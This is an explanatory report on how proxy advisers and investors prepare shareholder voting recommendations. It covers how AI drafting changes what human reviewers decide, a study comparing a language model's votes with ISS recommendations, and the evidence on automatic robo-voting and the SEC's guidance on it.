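# Human review of AI-drafted voting recommendations and professional advice

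## How shareholder voting advice works

Proxy voting means voting at a company's shareholder meeting on behalf of a shareholder. Pension funds, mutual funds and other large investors hold much of the stock in public companies, and the firms that manage their money usually cast their votes. Those firms often rely on proxy advisers, which research shareholder meetings and recommend how to vote. The two dominant advisers are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

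Software now drafts part of this advice, and a person reviews the draft before it becomes a recommendation or a vote. The reviewer may make a fresh judgement on the company's case or simply click to approve the draft. Much depends on the stages at which people still make decisions, and on how much time, information and authority they have.

### What shareholders vote on

At a typical annual meeting, shareholders elect directors, approve the choice of auditor and vote on executive pay, often in an advisory "say on pay" vote. A company may also ask them to approve a merger, a change to its charter or a plan for paying staff in shares. Shareholders can make their own proposals, on anything from voting rights to emissions targets, though this may become harder in the United States. According to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026), the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission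 (SEC), proposed in September 2026 to rescind Rule 14a-8, which has governed the inclusion of such proposals in company proxy statements for nearly 85 years.

*Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) puts the share of ballot items on which management, proxy advisers and investors all agree at around 95%. These include the election of unopposed directors and the approval of auditors. The contentious items include shareholder proposals, say-on-pay votes and contested elections. An investor can therefore match its proxy adviser on about 95% of votes without exercising much judgment, and the case for human review rests largely on the contentious items.

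### Why investors buy advice

An investment adviser is a firm that manages clients' money, and clients often give it the right to vote their shares. An adviser with this right has a duty to vote in the client's best interest (National Law Review, *SEC Supplements Proxy Voting Guidance for Investment Advisers*). In December 2026 the SEC (2026) reminded investment advisers that they and their clients may agree not to vote, to copy the votes of other shareholders, or to pass the choice through to the investors in a fund. State Street already offers pass-through voting in many of its funds (Bloomberg, *SEC urges BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street to advise clients on proxy votes*, 2026).

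Most large managers do vote, but voting is expensive. Lux and colleagues attribute the growth of proxy advice to rising legal expectations, especially in 2003, when the SEC began requiring registered investment advisers to have written voting policies and mutual funds to publish their voting records. Few managers had the staff to meet those expectations alone. In *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?*, Gonzalez-Sussman, Berenblat and Cohen describe diversified managers whose lean business models could not support independent analysis across thousands of meetings. A proxy adviser can study a company once and spread the cost over hundreds of clients. The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2019) lists hiring a proxy adviser as one way an investment adviser can meet its responsibilities.

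Clients who buy voting advice still decide how to vote. ISS's annual compliance statement, *Best Practice Principles for Providers of Shareholder Voting Research and Analysis* (2024), describes the firm's product as research and recommendations and leaves each voting decision with the client. Some clients have their own research teams and treat the report as one more input, some use it to pick out unusual meetings, and some buy from two proxy advisers and compare.

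### One meeting, from proxy statement to vote

Suppose a US company schedules its annual meeting for 20 May. Some weeks earlier it publishes a proxy statement, which sets out each item on the ballot, the board's recommendation and the supporting facts. ISS knows from its clients' holdings which of them own the stock. Its staff collect the proxy statement, tag each agenda item with a code for the type of issue, and gather the data the voting rules require. An analyst then prepares the benchmark report, which applies ISS's own standard rules, and at least one other person with relevant expertise reviews it. ISS then prepares recommendations under other policies.

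In 2024 ISS delivered its reports on US meetings an average of 21.7 days ahead, so clients would receive this one around 28 April. The company receives a free copy straight after publication. If the company points out a factual error or discloses something new and material, ISS may send clients an updated report or an alert. Glass Lewis has a similar process, described in its *Best Practice Principles for Providers of Shareholder Voting Research & Analysis*, and will also send investors a company's written response to its report.

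Proxy advisers run electronic voting platforms, and the SEC (2020) has described how such a system "pre-populates" an investment adviser's ballots with suggested votes. A pre-filled ballot already contains a recommended vote, which stands unless someone changes it. On the ISS platform, the investor can flag items for a closer look, vote against a recommendation, or change a vote already cast, until a cut-off set by intermediaries in the voting chain. In the example, the investor has about three weeks at most to read the report, consult colleagues and act. The company counts the votes on 20 May.

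Glass Lewis often publishes its advice closer to the meeting than average when shareholders are voting on a merger or a contested board election, because the parties keep negotiating and disclosing new information. Investors therefore tend to have the least time for some of the votes that need the most thought.

### Benchmark policies, custom policies and case-by-case guidelines

A benchmark policy is a proxy adviser's own set of standard voting rules. Under one 2026 rule, summarised in Akin's *ISS and Glass Lewis Publish 2026 Benchmark Proxy Voting Policies* (2025), ISS generally recommends voting against directors at companies whose share classes carry unequal voting rights, with exceptions that include convertible preferred shares. ISS revises its rules every year after a survey and a comment period, publishes them in November or December and applies them to meetings from February.

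A custom policy contains one client's voting rules. For example, a pension fund might instruct its proxy adviser to oppose any director who sits on more than four boards, regardless of the benchmark policy. Glass Lewis applies such instructions with software it calls a rules engine. Analysts categorise each proposal. The engine then looks up the relevant client rules, prompts the analysts for the data it needs, and generates a recommendation for each client once the data has been checked. In 2024, ISS administered more than 400 custom policies and linked about 90% of the shares it processed to them, but that figure does not show whether anyone at the client looked at the vote.

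Proxy advisers also sell ready-made policies for investors with a particular outlook, and the choice of policy can affect a recommendation more than any fact about the company. In the 2024 US season, ISS recommended against 3% of directors at S&P 500 companies under its benchmark policy and against 33% under the policy it designed for labour union funds.

A case-by-case guideline, which can appear in a benchmark or custom policy, lists factors to weigh but does not fix the answer. Georgeson's *ISS 2026 UK Europe Policy Updates* reports that ISS assesses environmental and social shareholder proposals this way, now with added attention to the effect on shareholder rights. Glass Lewis takes a similar approach to plans that pay staff in shares. It runs quantitative tests, then considers features such as limits on awards, performance conditions and whether the company may reprice options. Two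 competent analysts could disagree about the same plan.

Proxy advisers publish their general criteria, but no rule requires them to disclose in detail how much weight they gave each factor in a given recommendation (Iwasaki 2025, *Proxy Advisors Under Artificial Intelligence*). Outsiders seldom see how the factors were weighed, which makes it hard to tell a considered judgement from a mechanical one. This was already true before advisers used any AI.

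### Where a person can decide

Discretion requires that a reviewer is really able to reach a different conclusion on the merits, and does so when the merits call for it. A reviewer who has the right to disagree but no time to use it does not have discretion, and neither does one who has ample time but never disagrees, even when the evidence is plain.

The analyst who writes a recommendation has an early opportunity to exercise judgement. Glass Lewis wants its analysts to apply policy flexibly and use "bounded judgment", taking account of a company's size, performance and circumstances. Such judgements can differ widely. In 2024 AtriCure, a US company, asked shareholders to limit its officers' personal liability, as Delaware law had recently begun to allow. Glass Lewis opposed the change and ISS supported it. Lux and colleagues think reasonable analysts could disagree about the case, and they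 fault Glass Lewis for applying one house view to all of its roughly 1,300 clients. This criticism goes too far, since most of those clients vote under custom policies or processes, but it does apply to those that had adopted Glass Lewis's benchmark policy.

Investors can make their own voting decisions, but whether they do is disputed. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026) carries a speech by Brian Daly, in which he said that many investment advisers use a proxy adviser's recommendations as their default voting instructions. They can override the default, he said, but everyone knows "how much effort it takes, in any situation, to override a default setting". Glass Lewis objects to calling its benchmark policy a default, and says most investors who adopt it do so only after a thorough review. Both descriptions can be true, because an investor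 may choose a policy carefully in January and then let it fill in every ballot in May without exercising any discretion over the individual votes.

Approving a recommendation means letting it proceed, whether by signing it, clicking a button or letting a deadline pass. Reviewing it means checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion and being willing to change the conclusion if it doesn't. For example, a report might oppose a share plan because the company may reprice options. One reviewer reads the summary, finds it clear and releases the report. Another reads the plan, finds that repricing needs a shareholder vote, and sends the report back. If the summary had been right, both reviewers would have released the report, and the voting record would have been the same. Agreement with a recommendation is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone reviewed it.

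### Size, staff and season

By some estimates ISS and Glass Lewis hold roughly 90% of the market, according to Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues; Lux and colleagues put the American share at more than 90%. Smaller firms include Minerva, PIRC and EOS at Federated Hermes, which have signed the same industry code, as BPPG's *PPG signatories continue to improve best practice principle disclosures* records. The two leaders publish figures for different years:

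| | ISS, 2024 | Glass Lewis, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | about 51,500 meetings | 31,447 reports |
| Companies | about 35,000 | 22,648 |
| Staff | about 420 full-time research staff | about 558 employees of all kinds |
| Minimum qualification for analysts | bachelor's degree | bachelor's degree in a relevant field |
| Average publication before the meeting | 21.7 days (US), 17.0 days (elsewhere) | at least 19 days |

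For the same year, ISS reports about 1,600 clients in its compliance statement but about 2,000 in its *Form ADV Part 2A*, a regulatory brochure. Glass Lewis says it serves more than 1,300 investors, and its clients together manage $40 trillion.

ISS covers about 123 meetings a year for each of its 420 research staff. This is only a rough measure of workload. A separate team lightens the load by collecting data, but each report also needs a second reader, and some of the 420 work on custom policies or lead teams. Glass Lewis does not publish a count of its analysts. It produces about 56 reports per employee, but the number per analyst must be higher because the employee total includes client service, operations and management. ISS reports an average tenure of 5.6 years for its full-time analysts.

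The work is also spread unevenly over the year. The main seasons in the Americas, Europe and Asia fall in the months before late June, when ISS's *2025 Global Proxy Season Wrap-up Note* (2025) appeared, while those in Australia, India, New Zealand and South Africa come later in the year. Both firms take on temporary staff for the peak. Glass Lewis trains its seasonal Research Associates for three weeks and uses them mainly to collect and verify data, so that permanent analysts can concentrate on analysis. Investors, in turn, receive reports on many of their holdings within a few weeks of one another.

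These arrangements began to change in 2025. In October, Glass Lewis announced that it would retire its benchmark policy after the 2027 season and move every client to custom or thematic advice, which it attributed to advances in AI. A White House order in December put pressure on investors who follow proxy advisers, and early in 2026 JPMorgan and Wells Fargo turned to their own voting systems. When an investor's own software drafts the recommendation, the proxy adviser's analyst is no longer involved, and the person who reviews the draft at the investor may be the only one exercising discretion.

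## How AI drafts a voting recommendation

An analyst who drafts a voting recommendation by hand decides which facts to note, which rule applies, how much each factor counts and how to explain the result. Software can take over these tasks one by one. In *AI and the Fiduciary Test*, a Glass Lewis guide for investors, Brutian and Beigi (2026) describe the design they see most often in new products. Machine learning extracts data from company filings, algorithms apply the voting policy, and analysts look over the results.

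Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the proxy advisers themselves use AI. Iwasaki draws on an inquiry by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, which interviewed market participants and collected voluntary questionnaires between April and November 2022. Some proxy advisers used AI to gather and process information for their research, but those ESMA interviewed said it did not "directly or autonomously" contribute to their advice. Nobody outside the firms could verify this claim, and they made it before chatbots such as ChatGPT came into general use. By April 2026, Brutian and Beigi were describing some form of AI-assisted workflow at most major providers.

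### A proposal about executives' shares

The sponsor of a 2012 shareholder proposal at Abbott Laboratories, a US healthcare company, wanted senior executives to keep at least 75% of the shares they received as pay, after tax, until retirement age. Abbott already required its chief executive to own 175,000 shares. The sponsor argued that one year's awards would more than cover that requirement, since Abbott had granted him 200,000 performance shares and 295,000 options in 2010. The board answered that every officer had met or exceeded the company's targets, that other companies had similar ones, and that a stricter rule might push executives to leave early to get at their money.

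*Beyond Bias* (Lee and Souther, 2026) reproduces both sides' statements and ISS's case-by-case guideline. ISS considered the company's existing holding rules, the stock its officers owned, any policies that restrained risk-taking or continued after an executive left, and any problematic pay practices. It defined a "rigorous" ownership requirement as at least ten times base salary for the chief executive, and a "meaningful" retention ratio as at least half of the net shares kept for the long term. ISS did not specify how to combine the factors.

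### Finding the facts and the rule

An analyst working by hand might begin with the ten-times-salary test, which requires the chief executive's salary and the share price. Neither figure appears in the sponsor's or the board's statement. If the share price were $60, 175,000 shares would be worth $10.5 million, which passes the test only if the chief executive earns $1.05 million or less. The analyst would look up the salary elsewhere in the filing and do the calculation. A careful analyst might also notice in the board's reply that officers hold their required shares partly as equity awards. A target that executives can reach with stock the company gave them is weaker than one they must spend their own money to reach, though ISS did not mention this in its guideline.

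An extraction system collects the fields its designers have defined. If those include salary, share price and required holding, it can do the calculation for thousands of companies in the time an analyst needs for one. If the designers didn't think to define a field for the kind of shares that count, the draft will omit that fact without any sign that it is missing. Staff can still check the values the system finds, but the designers now choose what to look for at Abbott, and they make that choice once for all companies.

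Designers also have to decide which facts to treat as equivalent across countries. Brutian and Beigi point out that a non-executive director in Britain, an outside director in Japan and an independent director under American rules are different categories. A system that treats them as one will miscount independent directors in some countries, and a reader of the finished recommendation would have no way to notice.

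The proposal then needs a code for its type. In 2013 Abbott faced another shareholder proposal about executives' stock, which sought to limit early vesting after a takeover. A casual reader could confuse the two, but ISS has a separate code for each, and a wrong code can lead to the wrong rule being applied. Analysts used to choose the code after reading the resolution. If a firm automates this step, its staff may see only the proposals that the classifier could not place, and can miss those it miscoded with high confidence.

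Once the item has a code, a program such as Glass Lewis's rules engine can look up the policy, which analysts have codified beforehand, according to Glass Lewis's *Custom Policies to Advance Your Stewardship Goals*. A limit of four board seats is easy to codify, but somebody has to turn a word like "rigorous" into a threshold such as ten times salary, and the program can then report only whether Abbott passes or fails. Analysts who applied a policy by hand could consider whether the rule made sense for each company, whereas the person who codifies it considers this once, in advance, for every company the client holds.

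### Weighing the factors and writing the reasons

Suppose Abbott's stock ownership requirement is below ten times salary and the company has no retention ratio, but its officers own far more stock than it requires. The guideline would allow an analyst to support the proposal because the formal rules are weak, or to oppose it because the executives already have plenty at stake.

Designers can automate this choice by giving each factor a score. Whoever sets the scores then decides Abbott's case before anyone reads it. Alternatively, designers can give a language model the documents and the guideline and ask it for a vote. No person sets the weights in that case, and the wording of the request may affect the answer. Iwasaki cites experiments by Jiang and colleagues in which rewording a task changed language models' output even though its logic stayed the same.

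Iwasaki also sees a danger in training models on a proxy adviser's past recommendations. ISS's group sells consulting to companies as well as advice to investors. If consulting clients have tended to receive favourable recommendations, a model could learn to associate their names and habitual phrases with a favourable vote, and repeat the bias without anyone intending it. He presents this as a possibility and gives no example.

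The draft must also give reasons for the vote. Analysts who have to write out their reasons sometimes discover that the reasons do not hold up, but a language model can produce a fluent paragraph for either vote. One draft on Abbott might argue that a single year's awards could satisfy the ownership requirement, and another that every officer meets or exceeds it. Both points come from the documents. A reviewer who sees only one draft has little reason to suspect that the model could have written the other, and checking the draft against the filing will not help, because the filing supports it.

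### What is left for the reviewer

When a reviewer opens the draft, the software has already selected the facts, applied a rule, weighted the factors and written an explanation. The reviewer can correct a wrong salary or code fairly quickly. To disagree with the vote itself, the reviewer has to go back to the filing, look for what the extraction left out and weigh the factors again, which is most of the work the software was supposed to save. Iwasaki expects that as these systems become embedded, human discretion may gradually shrink to reviewing and approving what the machine has produced.

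AI may also change how firms release recommendations. ISS has a second person review every benchmark report, but a firm with an automated system could release recommendations on routine items in batches and hold back only those the system flags. Whoever sets the threshold for flagging would then decide which recommendations a person reads at all. Once released, a recommendation can go directly into an investor's pre-filled ballots.

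### A test on 5,185 proposals

Lee and Souther gave a language model the part of this work that depends most on judgement and compared its answers with those of ISS. They collected 5,185 shareholder proposals voted on at regular annual meetings of US companies between February 2009 and the end of 2021, leaving out contested elections, special meetings and proposals that management supported. They gave the model the text of each proposal, the sponsor's supporting statement and the board's reply. For the 4,566 proposals they could match to an ISS guideline, they ran a second test that also gave the model the guideline, with ISS's name removed.

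Lee and Souther used Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. They ran it on their own computers and switched off random sampling so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. They told it to act as an analyst at a proxy advisory firm, use only information from before the date of the proxy statement, and answer only "For" or "Against", with no explanation.

The model agreed with ISS on 71.7% of the proposals without the guideline and 75.0% with it, which Lee and Souther take as evidence that the guideline helped. However, the second test omits the 619 proposals that had no guideline, and the model agreed with ISS on only 42.8% of those in the first test. On the 4,566 proposals in both tests, the model agreed with ISS slightly more often without the guideline (75.6%) than with it (75.0%).

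The guideline did change which recommendations the model got wrong, if ISS is the standard. It matched more of ISS's "Against" recommendations (299, up from 169) and fewer of its "For" recommendations (3,127, down from 3,285). The results with the guideline were:

| | ISS: For | ISS: Against |
|---|---|---|
| Model: For | 3,127 | 599 |
| Model: Against | 541 | 299 |

ISS supported 80.3% of these proposals. A program that always answered "For" would therefore have agreed with ISS more often than the model did. The model also missed two-thirds of the cases in which ISS opposed a proposal.

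Agreement was lowest on case-by-case items. The model agreed with ISS on about 62% of them over the whole period, based on Lee and Souther's yearly figures weighted by the number of proposals. Answering "For" every time would have scored 74%. On proposals like Abbott's, about how long executives must hold their shares, the model agreed with ISS on 49.6% of 121 proposals, no better than chance. It agreed on 87% of proposals to limit early vesting.

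Case-by-case guidelines have also become more common. They made up 29% of the distinct ISS guidelines that applied to the sample in 2009, under 15% in 2011 and 2012, and about 45% in 2021. Their share of proposals was smaller, 27% in 2021, because many proposals fell under a few firmer guidelines. ISS now takes a case-by-case approach to environmental and social proposals, which extends the trend. Bloomberg Government's *Proxy Advisor ISS Retreats From Blanket ESG Voting Policy* (2025) reports that ISS generally supported requests for climate and diversity disclosures until the 2026 season. According to Cooley's *More on “ISS Releases 9 Benchmark Policy Updates for the US”*, the new approach also covers reports on human rights and disclosure of political contributions. The model agreed with ISS on 81% of proposals on political contributions, the most common social or environmental type in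 Lee and Souther's sample, but ISS's recommendations on them will probably be harder to predict now.

Seemingly minor choices in the set-up changed hundreds of answers. When Lee and Souther told the model to act as a fund manager voting for clients, its agreement with ISS fell to 72.2% and it gave 226 fewer "For" answers. Qwen3-Next, a larger and newer model from Alibaba, agreed with ISS on 66.3% of proposals when given the guidelines, and gave 692 fewer "For" answers than Llama. The companies, arguments and guidelines were the same in each case. A firm that picks a model and writes its instructions is therefore making voting decisions, even if the staff involved consider the work technical.

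### Why agreement with ISS is not accuracy

A recommendation from ISS is an opinion, and when the model disagrees with it, either could be right. Lee and Souther's data give some reason to doubt that ISS's recommendations are a reliable standard for scoring a model. In 2011 ISS opposed 44 of 107 proposals that the researchers had matched to guidelines requiring support without exceptions. Any model that followed the written guideline on those 44 proposals lost points. ISS may have had good reasons, for example if a company had already done what the sponsor wanted. The researchers may also have matched some proposals to the wrong guideline. The percentages don't show which explanation is correct.

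Agreement between the model and ISS can also mislead. If ISS supported the Abbott proposal because the chief executive's requirement falls short of ten times salary, and the model answered "For" because the sponsor's statement is long and persuasive, the study would count this as a success. This is a real possibility, because the model answered "For" more often when the proposal and supporting statement were longer. ISS also supported longer proposals more often, perhaps because sponsors with a good case write more. But Lee and Souther had instructed the model to give no reasons, so nobody can tell what its answers were based on.

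People can therefore cite the study for or against machine drafting. A supporter could say that a free, general-purpose model agreed with ISS three times out of four, despite having no training on ISS's recommendations and no access to its database. Its answers also contained some information that ISS's did not. Among proposals that ISS supported, shareholders gave 40% support on average when the model answered "For" and 34% when it answered "Against". Most of this gap disappears once the researchers control for the type of proposal and other factors. With those controls, a "For" from the model was associated with about 1.3 percentage points more support, compared with almost 20 points for a "For" from ISS.

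The supporter might add that a machine is harder to lobby. At companies that disclose hiring a governance consultant, ISS opposed proposals that the model supported in 19.9% of cases, compared with 12.3% at other companies. Lee and Souther consider this consistent with companies influencing ISS, but they do not claim to have shown it, and the disclosures rarely name the consultant. A company that works harder on its defence may also be giving ISS relevant facts that the model never received.

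Finally, Lee and Souther looked at failed proposals on environmental and social topics. Companies had more serious incidents of that kind in the following year if the model had answered "For", while ISS's recommendations did not predict these incidents. The result rests on about 300 proposals, and the researchers found no equivalent for governance. It suggests that the model can pick up signs of risk in the text, but it doesn't show whether a successful vote would have prevented any of the incidents.

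A critic could object that the model was most reliable on the items that needed it least, and did worse than a constant "For" on the case-by-case items, where a drafting system has to prove useful. But the 62% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two ISS analysts, working separately, would agree on the same case-by-case proposals. To find out whether the model or ISS was right, someone would have to read the disputed cases and compare the reasons. Lee and Souther propose AI as a complement to proxy advisers, and their results fit that role better than they fit a replacement. Reviewers can use a disagreement between the model and ISS to pick out proposals for a closer look, whichever is right.

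### Systems for sale and systems in-house

One research service from ISS STOXX, ISS's parent group, provides governance data without vote recommendations, so investors have to form their own view before voting. Another, Custom Lens, applies a client's own criteria and sets out the resulting recommendations, reasons and supporting data in a single document. The client can adopt those recommendations without first forming a view from the data.

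The group's 2026 roadmap goes further with PolicySteward, which is designed to deliver automated voting recommendations with research reports and written reasons. Those outputs cover most of the steps in the Abbott example. A buyer would still need to find out who reads a PolicySteward draft before the client does, and whether the client sees the factors that weighed against the recommendation.

Glass Lewis plans to replace its benchmark policy with several AI-powered perspectives on each vote, based on each client's own policies and investment philosophy. It now aims to make the switch in September 2027. Brutian and Beigi's most concrete example is Climate Intelligence, a product that assesses how companies manage climate risk. This is a narrower task than recommending votes, and they describe much of the wider system as still being built.

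JPMorgan calls its in-house system Proxy IQ, and Wells Fargo's runs on a platform from Broadridge, a company that handles much of the administration of shareholder voting. An investor could use such a system to gather facts for its staff, or to draft every vote and leave the staff to object. Clients can learn little about this from the names, so they would have to ask what steps the software performs, who wrote the rules and how many drafts the staff change.

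### Governing production or checking output

Brutian and Beigi argue that buyers should care more about where humans are involved than whether they are. In what they call an AI-first pipeline, technical staff design the system and analysts check its output for errors, which creates "a record of approval". In the design they prefer, governance experts first decide which data matter, how to compare them across countries and what the AI may conclude from them. Analysts then work at set checkpoints during production. Brutian and Beigi write that this design creates "a record of judgment".

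People who review large volumes of machine output under time pressure tend to defer to it, a problem known as automation bias. Reviewers face both conditions during proxy season. If experts have built good rules into the system, fewer errors should reach the reviewer.

The main example is an assessment of how well a board oversees the company, which draws on evidence scattered across an annual report, committee charters and investor presentations. The Glass Lewis system shows the analyst which documents and passages it used and how it reached its findings from them. The analyst can override a finding or change the underlying rules. With the Abbott proposal, a display like this would let a reviewer confirm in seconds that the salary came from the right table. It would help less with facts the system overlooked, because it shows only the sources the system used.

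Glass Lewis describes oversight at three levels. Analysts must approve high-stakes findings before clients see them, analysts also monitor output for odd patterns, and methodology specialists can change or stop a system that does not suit its purpose. Approving high-stakes findings is a check on output, so the preferred design includes some of what the guide criticises. Brutian and Beigi acknowledge that real systems often blend the two approaches and that outsiders cannot always see the boundary between them.

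They suggest that investors put five questions to any provider:

- **What governs the data?** The provider should be able to name who defined the data points and explain what happens when a filing is ambiguous.
- **What is the human actually doing?** For a contested board election outside the United States, say, the provider should describe when an analyst steps in, what evidence the analyst checks and what happens if the analyst disagrees with the AI.
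- **What does "investment-grade" data mean?** Brutian and Beigi want data that are accurate, consistent, complete, traceable, valid and timely, and they want the provider to explain how it meets each standard.
- **What did the designers build the AI to handle?** Designers who built a system for one country may have left assumptions in it that fail in another.
- **Who is accountable when the system reaches its limits?** A good answer includes a way to recognise such cases, a named person responsible and a record of what that person considered.

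These are good questions, particularly the one about the human's role, because a provider cannot answer it with a slogan. But Glass Lewis sells proxy research and is building the kind of system the guide recommends. Brutian and Beigi tell readers to ask when a provider began covering each market and whether it has analysts there, which favours a firm with 23 years of history over a new competitor. They report no error rates for either design and no figures on how often analysts override the AI, at Glass Lewis or elsewhere. An investor could reasonably ask for both. The guide's argument for involving experts early is plausible, but the guide doesn't test it.

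### Rules written in advance and unusual cases

Brutian and Beigi describe a shareholder vote at an unnamed medical device company, and the case somewhat weakens their argument. The company had agreed to sell itself for cash, but investors with more than a third of the shares opposed the deal, and the board adjourned the vote when defeat looked likely. It then held a "go-shop", a period in which a company looks for better offers after agreeing to a sale. The company contacted 21 potential bidders, signed two confidentiality agreements and received no competing offer. The buyer raised its price by roughly 10%, and the board presented the outcome as proof that shareholders had the best deal available.

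Glass Lewis still recommended voting against the sale. The go-shop terms required the company to give the original buyer a complete copy of any rival offer within one business day of the period's end, and the buyer then had four days to respond. A rival would have known that the original buyer would see its terms. Glass Lewis concluded that the process only looked like a competition, and it kept its recommendation through several amendments and a final price increase.

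A sensible rule written before this deal might have tested whether the company sought other bids, how many bidders it approached and whether the price went up. The deal would have passed all three tests. Brutian and Beigi say that an extraction pipeline could not have reached Glass Lewis's conclusion, which took long experience of how bidders behave. But rules that experts had written in advance could also have failed, unless one of those experts had foreseen this arrangement. In the guide's account, the conclusion came from somebody's judgement of this particular deal.

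Experts can add a rule afterwards. The system could then check every go-shop for disclosure terms of this kind, even after the analyst who first spotted the problem has left the firm. Advance rules are good at preserving judgements people have already made, and they can be applied more evenly than a tired analyst would manage at the height of proxy season. But someone still has to notice a new problem and have the discretion to depart from the rules.

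Lee and Souther's 619 proposals without a guideline give a rough idea of how the model behaves when it has no rule to apply. ISS supported 28% of them, while the model answered "For" on 79%. Many of these proposals were probably not very unusual, and ISS's consistent opposition may reflect an unwritten practice. Still, the model answered as readily as it did when a guideline applied, and usually gave the opposite answer to ISS.

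A firm can guard against this by sending an analyst every merger, every contested election and every item that no rule covers. That would have sent the medical device deal to a person, but probably not the Abbott proposal, which was a common type with its own guideline. The awkward fact about how officers met their targets appeared in only one sentence of the board's reply, and a system would escalate the proposal only if its designers had already thought to look for that fact.

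## How a default recommendation becomes a vote

Investors who vote through a proxy adviser's platform see a ballot pre-filled with the adviser's recommendations. A fund can set the platform to submit its ballots automatically on a chosen date if nobody has voted by then.

Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2024) studied this setting in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice*, using data from Glass Lewis on 333 institutions and about 25,000 of their funds and accounts, which voted at US meetings between 2011 and 2017. Most funds chose to submit four days before the meeting, which is usually three days before the voting deadline. Most of the others either submitted as soon as the recommendation arrived or left automatic submission switched off.

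### One ballot

The company from the first section meets on 20 May, and its investors receive the proxy adviser's report around 28 April. Suppose a fund owns 400,000 shares and uses the benchmark policy. The platform fills in "For" on the directors and the auditor, and "Against" on executive pay because, according to the report, the chief executive received two large share awards in one year. On 12 May the company files a reply explaining that the second award replaced shares the chief executive gave up when she left her last employer.

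Nobody at the fund opens the ballot. The platform submits it on 16 May, and on 20 May the company counts 400,000 votes against its pay plan. Nobody at the fund has formed a view on the chief executive's pay, but the vote looks the same as one from an investor who read everything and objected.

The fund could agree with the recommendation without doing any work, but to override it, someone there would have had to pick out this meeting from all the others that month, read the report and the company's reply, decide which was right, change one line and submit the ballot. They could still have replaced the vote after 16 May, until the cut-off.

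The submission setting matters as much as the recommendation. If the fund had chosen to submit immediately, it would have voted two weeks before the company replied. With automatic submission switched off, the same inattention would have resulted in no vote.

In the Glass Lewis data, people submitted only 36% of ballots by hand. Hu and colleagues inferred this from submission dates, counting a ballot as automatic if it went in on the fund's chosen day or four days before the meeting. This slightly overstates automatic voting, since a person can also vote on those days. But the measure is fairly accurate. Among funds that used the benchmark policy, 95.4% of the ballots classed as automatic matched the benchmark on every item, compared with the 100% expected from a perfect measure.

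### Robo-voting before generative AI

Researchers documented heavy reliance on proxy advisers long before language models could draft a recommendation. Iliev and Lowry (2015) found in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* that over 25% of US mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS, while others gave its advice little weight. In their 2013 post with the same title, they wrote that the funds relying on ISS had voted with it on nearly all items over five years.

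They also used six characteristics of each fund to estimate how much it stood to gain from doing its own research and how much that research would cost. Large funds, for example, can spread the cost over more money, and funds that hold shares for longer are more likely to benefit from a good outcome. On contentious votes, where agreement is less likely to be a coincidence, passive voters followed ISS on 86% of pay votes and 77% of governance votes, compared with 15% and 19% for active voters. ("Passive" describes how a fund votes, so an index fund can be an active voter.) Low agreement with ISS doesn't prove that a fund did its own research, because a fund that always sided with management would also disagree with ISS often.

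In *Proxy Advisors and Market Power*, a report for the conservative think tank the Manhattan Institute, Rose (2021) counted institutions instead of funds. He found 114 that voted in lockstep with a proxy adviser in 2020, 86% of them with ISS and 14% with Glass Lewis. Together, the 114 institutions managed more than $5 trillion. Their number had fallen by about 6% since 2019, but 33 of them were new to the practice.

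These counts depend heavily on the agreement threshold the researcher chooses. Rose cites a study by the American Council for Capital Formation, a pro-business group, which found 175 asset managers that voted with ISS more than 95% of the time. At 99%, the number fell to 82 and the assets they managed fell from more than $5 trillion to just over $1.3 trillion. The lower threshold proves little, because most ballot items are routine and investors usually agree with ISS on them, so a careful investor could exceed 95% without copying anyone. In his own earlier research, Rose required agreement above 99.5% across thousands of votes, which is much harder to reach by coincidence.

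### Following advice and being persuaded by it

A fund's vote can match a recommendation because the platform submitted the default, because someone read the report and found it convincing, or because the fund's own analyst reached the same conclusion. Only the first is robo-voting, but all three look the same in a voting record.

Estimates of ISS's influence have the same limitation. Iwasaki reports a study by Brav and colleagues (2022) in which a negative ISS recommendation was associated with a 50.7-point fall in institutional investors' support for management proposals, but only a 1.8-point fall among individual shareholders. If ISS were merely opposing proposals that everyone disliked, individuals' support should have fallen more. But individuals are an imperfect comparison because they pay less attention and tend to back management.

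Malenko and Shen (2016) came closer to isolating the effect of the advice. ISS's guidelines contained a cut-off, and ISS was more likely to oppose the pay plans of companies on one side of it. Companies just above and just below the cut-off were otherwise much alike, so a difference in support for their pay plans probably came from the recommendation. Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation reduced support for a say-on-pay proposal by 25 percentage points. This is good evidence that ISS changed votes, but it doesn't show how many of those voters had read ISS's reasons.

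The dates in the Glass Lewis data help here, because a report cannot have persuaded an investor who never opened the ballot. At funds on the benchmark policy, ballots submitted by hand departed from the benchmark more often than automatic ones, even when Hu and colleagues compared the same fund voting at the same company in different years. These funds also voted by hand more often when a proxy adviser opposed management or the meeting involved a contested election, which suggests that many of them were choosing which meetings to give their attention to.

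### The SEC's attempt to regulate automatic voting

In August 2019 the SEC suggested that investment advisers could check a sample of their pre-filled votes before the platform cast them, have a procedure for considering new information, and review contested matters more closely. That November it raised the stronger option of switching off pre-filled votes on contested matters. Rose points out that advisers would then have abstained on those items by default.

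The SEC dropped the idea in July 2020, saying it could create time pressure and raise costs for investors. Instead it issued a supplement to its 2019 guidance to address pre-filled ballots and automatic submission directly. The SEC asked investment advisers to consider whether their use of automatic voting served their clients' best interests. If advisers learned that a company had filed, or intended to file, a response to a recommendation before the deadline, they would probably need to consider it before voting. The SEC also asked them to consider telling clients how much they used automatic voting, and checking whether their contracts let a proxy adviser exploit its early knowledge of how they planned to vote.

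In the example above, a fund that knew about the company's reply on 12 May would have had to consider it before the ballot went in on 16 May. But the SEC tied this expectation to what the investment adviser knew. A fund that never looked might never have learned of the reply, so the supplement put less pressure on the least attentive investors. The disclosure request could have reached them. Rose found that most of the robo-voting institutions he studied in 2020 did not adequately describe their voting strategies to their clients.

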